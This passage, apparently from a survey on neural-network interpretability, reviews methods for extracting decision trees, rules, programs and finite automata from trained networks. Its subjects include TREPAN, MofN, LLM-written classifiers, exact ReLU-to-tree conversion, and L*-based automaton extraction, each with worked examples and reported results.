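On all four tasks, the TREPAN trees were more accurate than the trees trained on labels, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. They also had fewer nodes, although each node could hold several conditions. TREPAN and C4.5 used about the same number of conditions on heart disease and voting (roughly 20 each). On promoters TREPAN used twice as many as C4.5, and on protein coding it used 36, compared with 155 for C4.5.

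Craven and Shavlik do not report how often the tree repeats the network's errors, but with two classes we can calculate it from their averages. The share of cases that both network and tree get wrong is (fidelity + network error + tree error − 1) / 2. For promoters this is (0.857 + 0.094 + 0.124 − 1) / 2, or 3.75% of cases. The network errs on 9.4%, so the tree shares about 40% of its mistakes. On heart disease and voting, the trees reproduced most of the network's mistakes, which is good evidence that TREPAN captured something particular to those networks. The promoter tree agreed with the dataset's labels more often (87.6%) than with the network (85.7%).

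Craven and Shavlik also don't report the fidelity of the trees trained on labels, which would be a useful baseline, but we can put limits on it. On heart disease, C4.5's error rate was 13.5 percentage points higher than the network's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.5% of cases. C4.5's fidelity was therefore at most 86.5%, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On promoters, the same reasoning puts C4.5's fidelity between 75% and 94%. TREPAN's 85.7% lies inside that range, so a tree trained without the network's answers might have matched the network just as well.

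Craven's thesis extends the tests to six tasks, with at least 10,000 cases per node and trees of up to 31 nodes. He says he chose the tasks because networks did better on them than tree learners, so the results are little evidence about tasks where a tree trained on labels is already as good. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. For diagnosing faults in telephone lines, he extracted trees from a group of twenty networks with about 10,800 weights and biases in total. The trees averaged 9.5 tests and agreed with the group on 89.3% of cases. The promoter trees were much less readable. They had about 12 tests containing 105 references to features, while C4.5's trees had only seven references and were not significantly less accurate.

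Craven also tried TREPAN on a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict changes in the dollar–mark exchange rate. He reduced the network's output to "up" or "down" and grew a tree. The tree's fidelity reached nearly 80% with the first test and barely changed as TREPAN added more nodes. Trading on the final five-test tree's predictions would still have produced gains and losses close to the network's over the 216 test days. Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so their sign flipped often, and the tree followed the large predicted movements better than the small ones. The trading result is only suggestive because it covers a single stretch of days, but it is a reason to check how close a network's outputs are to the decision threshold before dismissing a tree with 80% fidelity.

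Later researchers still used one tree for the whole network but changed how to grow it. *Single Tree Approximation*, an online entry on these methods, describes two successors. One extends TREPAN with four ways of choosing splits, meant to keep the tree small by finding the most relevant features. The other imitates a group of networks using genetic programming, which breeds and selects candidate trees over many generations.

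### Rules from grouped weights

Shavlik had earlier worked on a method that uses the network's internal structure. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) translate a rough set of expert rules into a network, with a unit for each conclusion in the rules. They train this network on examples, which adjusts the rules, and then translate it back into rules. Because each unit started out as a named conclusion, the extracted rules can use the same names, provided that training has not changed what the units respond to.

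The last step uses a method called MofN. When several connections into a unit have similar weights, how many of them are active matters much more than which ones. MofN therefore groups each unit's incoming connections by similar weight and gives every connection its group's average. It drops the groups that never affect whether the unit switches on, retrains the biases to repair some of the damage, and writes each unit as a rule about how many conditions must hold.

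In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has seven incoming connections, three with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. Two strong connections contribute 12.2, while one strong connection and all four weak ones contribute only 10.5. If the unit's threshold lies between these totals, the weak connections never affect whether it switches on. The method deletes them, leaving the rule that the unit switches on when at least two of the three strong connections are active.

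Towell and Shavlik tried this on an earlier promoter dataset, with 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The experts' 14 rules classified none of the 106 sequences as promoters, because they required exact matches, which are rare in real promoters. After training, the network had about 3,000 connections. The rules extracted from it were significantly more accurate on new sequences than those from C4.5 and other symbolic learners, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the network's. They were also more flexible than the experts' rules. One rule for the region about 35 positions before the gene requires any three of five listed nucleotides. The trained network no longer used the experts' rules about the twist of the DNA molecule, and the extracted rules left them out. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence against the biological hypothesis behind those rules, but it shows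 only that this network didn't need them for these sequences.

For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote a program that searched for every combination of inputs sufficient to switch on each unit. For the promoter network, it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and these rules were less accurate than the MofN rules. There were far fewer MofN rules, but some of them are still weighted sums with negative terms, which Towell and Shavlik call "somewhat murky".

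On the training examples, the MofN rules agreed with the promoter network about 99% of the time, but only 10% of the time where the network was wrong. There can't have been many such cases, since the network had been trained on these examples, but the pattern was similar on a second task. On splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that cells cut out when they make proteins, agreement was 93% overall and 31% on the network's errors. The extracted rules were also more accurate than the splice-junction network on new sequences. Towell and Shavlik think that deleting weak connections removed quirks that the network had picked up from its training examples. This helps if we want better rules for biology, but the rules then misdescribe the network's quirks, which a person inspecting the network may need to know about.

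Craven objects that this kind of method assumes hidden units are either on or off, whereas trained networks often use intermediate values. A network may also spread one derived feature over many hidden units, in which case a rule for each unit explains little. TREPAN avoids these problems by not using the hidden units to build its explanation.

### Programs written by language models

TREPAN and MofN can produce only rules of a fixed form. A language model that writes code can propose almost any short program and can predict, to some extent, which programs will be useful. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) uses this ability in a system called CLIPPER, which replaces the rule search in an existing rule learner, SLIPPER, with a request to a language model.

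CLIPPER builds its program one rule at a time. It gives every training example a weight and shows the language model up to 100 examples, favouring those with large weights. The model returns a small Python function that answers yes or no, such as a function that checks for a certain word or for an income above some level. CLIPPER runs the function on the whole training set. Let p be the total weight of the positive examples that it picks out, and q the total weight of the negative ones. If the rule separates the classes well enough, CLIPPER keeps it and gives it a score of

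α = ½ ln(p/q),

leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies the weights of the positive examples picked out by e^(−α) and those of the negative ones by e^α.

For example, if p is 0.30 and q is 0.05, then α is about 0.90. The weight of the positive examples falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and the weight of the negative ones rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Because the two weights are now equal, the same rule would get a score of zero if the model proposed it again. The next sample also contains more of the cases that the rules so far get wrong. The finished program runs without a language model. It adds up the scores of all the rules that apply to an input, together with a default score that is usually negative, and answers "yes" if the total is positive.

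Kumar and colleagues chose SLIPPER as their main baseline because it performed best in 4,510 runs with 12 learners. The tests used eight tables of data on subjects such as income, strokes, reoffending and the safety of drinking water. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, CLIPPER made fewer errors than SLIPPER at every training size when both were limited to 100 examples per rule. With 1,200 training examples, the average error was 22.5% for CLIPPER and 23.4% for SLIPPER. SLIPPER normally has no such limit, and the comparison is closer when it is removed. CLIPPER then won at eight of nine training sizes, but only when given a table of the best single condition for each column, which SLIPPER's own search supplied. SLIPPER was still better at the largest size, 2,000 examples.

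CLIPPER's advantage over SLIPPER was much larger on text. In five tasks, which were spotting spam or judging whether a review was favourable, both systems could only test whether certain words were present. With 750 examples, CLIPPER's error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. Kumar and colleagues also compared CLIPPER with RuleChef, which also has a language model write rules, on customers' questions to a bank. With 200 training examples, a version of CLIPPER that let the model check its rules against the training set had an error of 8.0%. With 100 or more examples, RuleChef's error stayed between about 35% and 40%, partly because its rules labelled only about half of the test questions. The loop also lowered CLIPPER's average error on the tables with 1,200 examples, to 22.4% from the 24.8% that Kumar and colleagues found when they asked the model for a complete classifier in one go.

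Some of this success comes from what the language model learned in training. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the tables with meaningless codes, the average error with 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Renaming hides the meaning of a column, but it also makes a public dataset harder to recognise, so the test cannot separate general knowledge from memory of these particular tables. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CLIPPER also beat SLIPPER on a text dataset whose labels appeared after the model's training ended (6.9% error against 8.4%).

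*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for tasks with an exact answer, such as deciding whether a number is prime or whether certain positions of a string contain an even or odd number of ones (parity). Short programs solve both tasks. In principle, we could try every program from the shortest upwards and stop at the first that fits the examples, but there are about 10²¹ strings of just ten characters. LLM-PV, the paper's system, instead asks a language model for candidate programs, runs each one, and keeps the program with the fewest errors on examples set aside for this purpose. It does not pass the results back to the model.

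LLM-PV often found the exact rule from 200 labelled examples, and its programs worked on inputs far longer than any in the examples. In one run on prime numbers, the model first tried simple rules about digits, then remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for checking whether a number is prime. Transformers trained on the same examples often fitted them but failed on longer inputs.

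Singhal and colleagues motivate the approach with a classical guarantee. If some program of L characters is correct, and the alphabet has k characters, then with probability 1 − δ the first program that fits m examples has an error of at most

[L ln k + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

With 200 examples, 128 possible characters and 95% confidence, this bound is 28% for a program ten characters long. Beyond 38 characters, a length most useful Python functions exceed, it is over 100% and guarantees nothing. The programs' success on long inputs is therefore an experimental finding, and probably depends heavily on the model having seen similar algorithms before.

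### From learning to extraction

CLIPPER and LLM-PV learn from the labels in a dataset, not from a source network. A good score therefore shows that a language model can write an accurate classifier, but not that the method has extracted knowledge from another classifier.

The change to the code would be small. In CLIPPER, the researcher would replace each label with the network's decision, so that p and q measured agreement with the network. In LLM-PV, they would select the candidate that best matched the network on the examples set aside. With either method, they could also have the network classify new inputs, as TREPAN does. They would then use fidelity to the network on fresh inputs as the final score and report agreement on the network's errors separately.

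But the prior knowledge that helps these systems with labels could make them worse at extracting a network's rules. For the medical classifier that relies on the scanner's serial number, a language model asked for a rule about disease will tend to suggest blood pressure or age. Testing those rules against the network's decisions would show that they are poor, but it wouldn't reveal a better rule that nobody had proposed. One precaution is to hide the column names, which made results only slightly worse in Kumar and colleagues' test. Another is to supply a table of the best condition for every column, as they did for CLIPPER, so that the serial number would appear even if it seemed irrelevant.

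A clearer example of the problem is a transformer that has learned parity for short strings but gives wrong answers on long ones. LLM-PV might well return the correct parity program. That would be ideal for someone who wants to compute parity, but it would misdescribe the transformer's behavior on every long string the transformer gets wrong. A language model that can already write the correct program may be slow to suggest one with the same failures. Stanton and colleagues' control, which puts a second network through the same procedure, would help show whether a program came from the transformer or from the language model.

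### What the answers leave out

A tree or program learned from a network's answers also depends on which inputs the network is asked to classify. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are men and a tenth of all patients are pregnant. About 5% of the patients generated at the root of the tree will be pregnant men. The network will still classify them, and its answers will influence which test the tree uses first. Craven reduces the problem by re-estimating the frequencies at lower nodes where they have clearly changed. Below a test for sex, the patients generated for the male branch would no longer include pregnant men. Dependencies between features that the tree has not yet tested remain a problem.

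He says drawing inputs evenly from the whole space of possibilities would be reasonable for someone who wants the same fidelity everywhere. He preferred realistic inputs because a small tree usually can't match the network everywhere, and it is better for it to be right where cases actually occur. As a result, TREPAN can miss rare behaviour. Even if the sample includes an input that triggers it, TREPAN needs more than one disagreement to build a branch.

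A change in the kind of input doesn't always lower a tree's agreement with its network by much. Craven used TREPAN to extract a tree from a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop at a floor or continue. TREPAN learned from a period when all the passengers were going down. The tree had only four tests, and it agreed with the network on about 90% of decisions, including during simulated periods with passengers going up. To judge the 90%, we would need to know how often the network chose its more common action. The change was also fairly mild, since the building and simulator stayed the same.

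As a safeguard, automata learners also request an input on which their current guess is wrong, but for a large network there is usually no guarantee that a search will find one. Even complete agreement between the guess and the network would not show how the network works. TREPAN can produce the same tree, 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃}, for the counting and pairwise alarm networks. Fractional readings would distinguish the two networks, but TREPAN draws its query values from the training data, so its queries would never include them if the sensors had only reported 0 or 1.

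The difference does show in the weights. Towell and Shavlik treat each hidden unit as on or off and read its rule from its weights. Read this way, the counting network gives one rule, "at least two of three". The pairwise network gives four rules, one for each pair of sensors and one that raises the alarm if any of those three applies. Their method also changes the network before describing it, by averaging weights and deleting groups of them, whereas later methods such as NN2Rules try to convert the weights exactly.

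## Exact conversion of a network into a decision tree

The algebra that turned the alarm network's weights into a rule works for any ReLU network. Unlike a tree learned by TREPAN, the resulting program agrees with the network on every input, including fractional sensor readings. The main difficulty is the program's length.

### One linear rule for each pattern of active units

A ReLU unit is active when its weighted sum is above zero and inactive otherwise. If we know which units are active, we can delete the inactive ones and drop the ReLU from the rest. Only additions and multiplications by fixed weights remain, so each class score is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. The activation pattern is the list of which units are active. A network has finitely many patterns, each with its own linear rule, so a finite set of these rules describes it completely.

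Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its decision is "positive" when the score h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is above zero. There are four patterns.

| h₁ active (x₁ + x₂ > 1) | h₂ active (x₁ > x₂) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 | negative |
| no | yes | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | negative, because x₁ > x₂ |
| yes | no | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | positive when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 |
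| yes | yes | 2x₂ − 1.5 | positive when x₂ > 0.75 |

The last score comes from (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, where x₁ cancels out. Put together, the rows give this program:

```
if x1 + x2 <= 1:   negative
else if x1 > x2:   positive if x2 > 0.75, otherwise negative
else:              positive if x1 + x2 > 1.5, otherwise negative
```

For the input (0.9, 0.8), the program takes the second line and returns "positive". In the network, h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0.1, so the score is 0.1, which gives the same decision.

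A shorter program makes the same decision on every input. It returns "positive" when x₂ exceeds 0.75 and x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the first condition guarantees the second; otherwise, the second guarantees the first. We learn more about the network from the longer program, because its first two tests, which the shorter program lacks, mark where h₁ and h₂ switch on.

With more layers, the sum entering a later unit depends on which earlier units are active, so the conversion recalculates that unit's test on each branch in terms of the original inputs. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents an algorithm called EC-DT that builds such a tree with one level per hidden unit. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an equivalent tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one whose signals never loop back). *Equivalent and Compact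 Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for networks that control a system by choosing the action with the highest score.

The conversion is only approximate for hidden units with curved functions, such as the sigmoid, because straight pieces have to stand in for the curves. It stays exact with a sigmoid at the output of a two-class network, because the sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input exceeds zero. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so transformers need other methods.

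### How the number of rules grows

Some activation patterns are impossible. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a straight line, and three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, although three units have eight on-off combinations. In general, one layer of n units on d inputs produces at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For 20 units on 10 inputs, the sum is 616,666, compared with 1,048,576 on-off combinations. With 40 units on the same inputs, the maximum rises to about 1.2 billion. These are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer regions, but each further layer can divide them again.

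The network is much smaller than its tree because the branches share weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this sharing to train trees. In its design, M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, where each test uses a weighted sum of the inputs. Writing out such a tree in full repeats the shared weights on every branch.

### Trees for the data at hand

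*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tree smaller by building only the branches that a dataset uses. Its algorithm, RENTT, runs every case through the network, layer by layer, and records the activation patterns that occur. RENTT adds a node only if at least one case reaches it, and calculates the node's test from the weights and the pattern so far. Each leaf holds the linear rule for its complete pattern.

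Eight of the nine converted networks had hidden layers of 8 and 4 units, and their trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. The ninth had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and used 54 features of a patch of land, such as elevation and soil type, to predict which of seven types of forest covers it. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes, although the network had only 5,831 weights and biases.

In tests on three datasets, RENTT's run time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, while EC-DT's grew to the power of about 19. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory, while EC-DT would need about 10⁵⁷ seconds. The omitted branches explain much of this difference. Each case follows a single path with at most one test per hidden unit, so the tree cannot have more tests than the number of cases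 multiplied by the number of hidden units.

The same shortcut limits the claim of exactness. Monke and colleagues report that the trees' outputs equal the networks' up to rounding error, but they built the trees from the training and test data together. An input with a new activation pattern would reach a point where the tree has no branch. RENTT could add the branch only if the original network were still available. Monke and colleagues also describe a stricter version that would remove only the patterns that no input can produce. That tree would be exact for every input, but it would take much more time and memory.

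They consider the trees too complex to understand directly and propose reading the weights in the leaves instead, which show how the score responds to each input within one region. For instance, a network trained to compute the absolute value of a number correctly had a weight of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Monke and colleagues call such explanations "ground truth", which is fair for small changes that stay inside a region.

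A leaf's weights can be misleading about larger changes to the input. In the two-input network, the score is 2x₂ − 1.5 when both units are active, so x₁ has a weight of zero there. The input (0.8, 0.78) is in this region and is classified as "positive". If we lower x₁ to 0.7, h₂ switches off, the score becomes −0.02, and the answer changes to "negative". The zero weight is correct within the region, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that x₁ doesn't matter for this input.

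### Removing impossible branches

In his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Dortmund, *Towards Formal Explainability*, Schlüter (2025) aims for trees that match the network exactly on every input. He builds on algebraic decision trees, whose leaves hold values that one can add or combine. In his version, each internal node tests a weighted sum and each leaf holds a linear function. Because these trees can be composed like functions, he converts a network one layer at a time and prunes the tree after each step.

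The pruning removes paths whose tests contradict each other. In ReLU(3 ReLU(x) + 2), for example, the outer unit's input is always at least 2, so the unit is always active and two of the four activation patterns are impossible. Contradictions are harder to spot in larger trees, but every path is a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, can determine whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the algorithm deletes the path and everything below it.

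Schlüter reduces the number of these checks by storing, for each path, an input that satisfies it. The branch that this input takes at the next test must be possible, so only the opposite branch needs a new check. A tree with n leaves then requires n checks.

A further step merges leaves by removing any test whose branches both lead to the same class. In the two-input network, a tree that tests h₁, then h₂, then the score has seven tests. When h₁ is inactive, the score can never be positive, so pruning removes the two score tests on that side. Both remaining branches there lead to "negative", so merging removes the test for h₂ as well. That leaves the four tests of the program above. Pruning and merging do not produce the program with two tests, because they delete parts of the tree without reorganising it.

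Schlüter converted 3,000 networks, each with 2 to 4 layers of 5 to 20 units, trained on six datasets. He found impossible paths in every architecture, and they made up a larger share of the paths deeper in the tree. In the first layer they appeared only when the layer had more units than inputs, as the formula for regions predicts. Merging seldom spread beyond the last few levels. He concludes that larger networks may need simplifications that change some of their decisions, so the conversion would no longer be exact.

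### Rules and circuits for discrete inputs

If every input is a category, such as a colour or a type of job, the tests no longer need weighted sums. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. One hidden unit adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, adds 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5. The result is above zero only for a red tomato that is medium or big, so the unit's test can be written as a condition on colour and size. NN2Rules writes every unit in the first layer as a list of such conditions, each with the linear rule that applies under it, and then combines these lists layer by layer. The finished program classifies a tomato as ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

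Lal and Mithal tested the method on networks with hidden layers of 6 and 3 units, after sorting any numerical inputs into three bins. The full list of rules has a fidelity of 100% by construction. They also tried a shorter list of only the rules that apply to at least one training case, and compared it with a simplified TREPAN that queries the network only on the training cases.

| | Income | Contraception | Nursery admission | Cars |
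|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 108,864 | 18,432 | 12,960 | 1,728 |
| Distinct positive training cases | 1,793 | 344 | 6,663 | 414 |
| Rules, full list | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
| Rules, shorter list | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |
| Fidelity, shorter list | 99.2% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Fidelity, simplified TREPAN | 94.9% | 93.6% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Agreement on the network's errors, shorter list | 98.2% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
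| Agreement on the network's errors, simplified TREPAN | 85.5% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 38.5% |

For income, the full list has 12,802 rules, about seven times as many as a list that memorises every positive training case. Unlike that list, it covers all 108,864 possible inputs, but it is too long to show a reader how nine hidden units predict income. It is this long partly because NN2Rules takes the features in a fixed order to combine lists quickly, which splits a broad rule into several narrow ones.

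On nursery admissions, Lal and Mithal dropped the 38 of 280 rules that the training data never used, and overall fidelity fell by 1.5 percentage points. But the shorter list then agreed with the network on only about half of the network's errors, fewer than the simplified TREPAN did. The car figures are less informative because the test set may have contained as few as 13 network errors, in which case the two methods differ by two cases.

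A program that reuses its parts can be much shorter than a tree or a list. Suppose a unit switches on when at least 10 of 20 binary inputs are on. A tree that tests one input at a time must contain 352,715 tests. Most of these are repetitions, because the next test depends only on how many of the inputs tested so far were on. After twelve inputs, for example, a program can send every path with the same count to the same next test. Merging paths this way reduces the total to 110 tests. The result is a decision diagram, a kind of Boolean circuit, which is a program made of simple logical operations on zeros and ones.

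*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2020) uses this idea to compile whole networks whose inputs and units take only two values. The method converts each unit into a circuit, then combines the circuits in a form that lets a computer efficiently answer many questions about the network, such as how many inputs must change before the decision does. Experiments on handwritten digits showed that two networks trained on the same data could both be very accurate but differ greatly in how many changed pixels they tolerated. The circuits in these experiments were compact, but there is no general guarantee that a larger network's circuit will stay small.

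### What people can do with an exact program

Following one input through the forest network's tree could take 96 tests, each a weighted sum of 54 features. That is 5,184 multiplications, compared with 5,728 for running the network itself. The tree therefore fails the criterion that a person can reasonably work through each step, even for one input. To know what the network does in general, we would also have to understand millions of other branches.

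Experiments suggest that a program's form, as well as its size, affects how easily people understand it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave people problems to solve with tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and rules containing weighted sums. People answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked participants to work out the output of a set of rules and to check suggested outputs. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. Trees converted from networks would therefore probably be hard to understand, because their tests are weighted sums with no familiar names.

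A program that people can follow may still not help them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made participants less able to detect and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

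These participants had at most eight weights to consider, while one test in a converted tree can have dozens. The experiments didn't involve trees extracted from networks, so we can't infer how an engineer with time and software would do with one. Monke and colleagues ran no user study. They cite a 2025 paper by Suh and colleagues whose title reports that fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers validate their explanations with people.

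### Checking properties without reading the program

A computer can use a tree that is far too long for a person to read. For example, we can use the exact conversion of the two-input network to check whether raising an input can ever turn a positive decision into a negative one. It cannot, because the decision is positive when x₂ exceeds 0.75 and x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and raising either input cannot make these conditions false. This holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which neither a test set nor a tree with 99% fidelity could prove. It is not obvious from the weights, because raising x₁ can raise h₂, which counts against "positive".

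For larger trees, Schlüter proves that a computer can check a property leaf by leaf if it can check the property on any one region bounded by linear inequalities. Many useful properties can be checked this way, such as "no applicant with an income below this level receives a loan". For each leaf, linear programming either finds an applicant who breaks the rule or shows that none exists. The worst-case running time is the time for one check multiplied by 2ʰ, where h is the length of the longest path, so exponential growth remains a problem even when a computer does the checking.

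Schlüter used the trees to look for discrimination. He invented a bank whose past decisions required women to earn $8,000 a year more than men of the same age for an even chance of a loan, and trained 50 networks on those decisions. Each network had three inputs (income, age and gender) and ten hidden units. He converted each one twice, once with gender fixed as male and once as female. Subtracting one tree from the other gives the exact combinations of age and income at which gender alone changes the decision. With real census data, which had more features, he plotted the decisions on two-dimensional slices, which cannot rule out discrimination outside those slices.

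Such proofs require a program that is exact on every input in question. A RENTT tree isn't enough, because a violation could lie on a branch that no example in the dataset reaches. We must also be able to state the property in terms of the network's inputs. For the medical classifier that relies on the scanner's serial number, we could ask whether changing that number ever changes the diagnosis. It is much harder to check that an image classifier recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show one.

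## String-recognising networks tested beyond familiar inputs

The exact conversions above apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs. A network that decides whether a string is a valid e-mail address has to handle strings of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs, and every test set stops at some length. But researchers often know the exact rule for such a task, so they can generate strings longer or more deeply nested than any in the training data and check both the network and the extracted program against the correct answers.

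Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state vector, and calculates a new state vector from the old one and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier uses the final state vector to accept or reject the string.

### Finite automata and the L* algorithm

A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a finite list of states instead of a vector of real numbers. To define one, we specify its symbols, its states, the state it starts in, the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and which states count as accepting. Two states are enough to recognise strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

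```
start in the state "even"
on reading 0:  stay in the current state
on reading 1:  switch to the other state
at the end:    accept if the state is "even"
```

On the string 1011, this automaton moves from "even" to "odd", stays there, returns to "even" and ends in "odd", so it rejects the string. It gives the right answer at any length, although it stores only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Some tasks, such as matching brackets nested to any depth, are beyond any finite automaton, because they require counting without limit and a finite automaton has a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can match brackets if the depth has a maximum.

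In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns from a "teacher", in this case the trained network, that answers two types of query. A membership query is a string, which the teacher accepts or rejects. An equivalence query is a complete automaton, which the teacher either confirms or answers with a counterexample, a string that the automaton and the teacher classify differently.

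L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them. Suppose the network accepts a string when its number of 1s is divisible by three. L* queries the network on the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the network accepts only the first two. Nothing so far separates 1 from 11, so L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. The teacher returns the counterexample 111, which the network accepts. L* then also tests each string with another 1 appended.

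| String so far | Answer if it ends here | Answer if a 1 follows |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |

The three rows differ, so L* now proposes three states, and this automaton is correct.

### How the network's states supply counterexamples

We answer a membership query by running the network. An equivalence query is much harder, because we cannot compare the network and the automaton on infinitely many strings. We could try random strings, but finding one on which the two disagree may take very long if such strings are rare.

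Weiss and colleagues instead build a second, rougher automaton from the network's state vectors. They divide the space of possible vectors into regions, starting with a single region that covers the whole space, and treat each region as a state. To find which state follows a region, they take one vector from it, feed the network the next symbol, and note which region the new vector falls into. The algorithm then runs the same strings through both automata, shortest first. If the network classifies one of these strings differently from the L* automaton, that string is a counterexample.

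A conflict can also arise when two strings end in the same region but in different states of the L* automaton. L* never proposes redundant states, so some continuation must be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. The algorithm adds that continuation to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network classifies either one differently from the L* automaton, the algorithm has found a counterexample. Otherwise the network classifies the two extended strings differently from each other, so the region was too coarse, and the algorithm splits it by fitting a boundary between the vectors.

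Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, but finding none doesn't prove that the automaton is right. In the divisible-by-three example, the vectors after 1 and after 11 might fall into the same region. The wrong two-state automaton also puts these strings in the same state, so the search finds no conflict and stops without trying 111. To make such mistakes less likely, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start, and make the first split much finer than the later ones.

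### Misclassified strings behind perfect test scores

The method worked well on small tasks. For seven standard languages of 0s and 1s, it recovered the intended automaton from each network in under two seconds. It also recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata.

Extraction of this kind dates from the 1990s, and Barez and colleagues see similarities to it in current research on the internals of language models. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals. With only two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method on their networks, the extracted automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

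They then trained two recurrent networks to recognise balanced brackets with letters scattered among them. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, including some with brackets nested 11 deep. L* proposed a series of automata that matched brackets to increasing depths. After 400 seconds, the automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead, L* reached only two levels for one network and three for the other, with agreement of 87.1% and 94.2%. Only two of the 28 symbols are brackets, so random strings rarely contain deeply nested, balanced brackets and rarely expose an automaton that fails on them. The region-based search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted.

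The method found more mistakes of this kind in three other networks, each of which had scored 100% on both its training strings and 2,000 test strings.

| Task | A string the network wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple e-mail addresses | `25.net` | 134 | close to chance |
| Letters mixed with the digits 1 to 5 in order | `aca11` | 118 | 100% |
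| Simple lists in square brackets | `[S,,` | 441 | 100% |

The e-mail network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, but this is compatible with its perfect test score. Weiss and colleagues made the 1,000 invalid strings in the 2,000-string test set by randomly editing valid addresses. By the rule of three, the absence of mistakes on those 1,000 shows only that the network accepts fewer than about 0.3% of strings produced this way. Strings like 25.net may be much rarer than that.

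Extraction revealed errors in the e-mail network but did not produce a usable program. L* does not tolerate noise, and when a network behaves irregularly, the algorithm keeps adding states to the automaton until time runs out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the e-mail network had learned.

In the digits task, L* proposed exactly the automaton for the intended rule, which requires all five digits in order, after 9.5 seconds. The search ran for another 85 seconds before it found a counterexample, aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. If Weiss and colleagues had stopped the extraction at the first automaton, they would have had a short program that was correct for the task but didn't describe what the network had learned.

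### Automata from transformers

A transformer passes no state vector from one symbol to the next, because each position can draw directly on many others. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, treat the activations just before the output as the state and otherwise follow the method of Weiss and colleagues. They extract Moore machines, automata whose states can carry any label instead of only "accept" or "reject". They trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. When a transformer had learned the language, the method recovered the intended machine.

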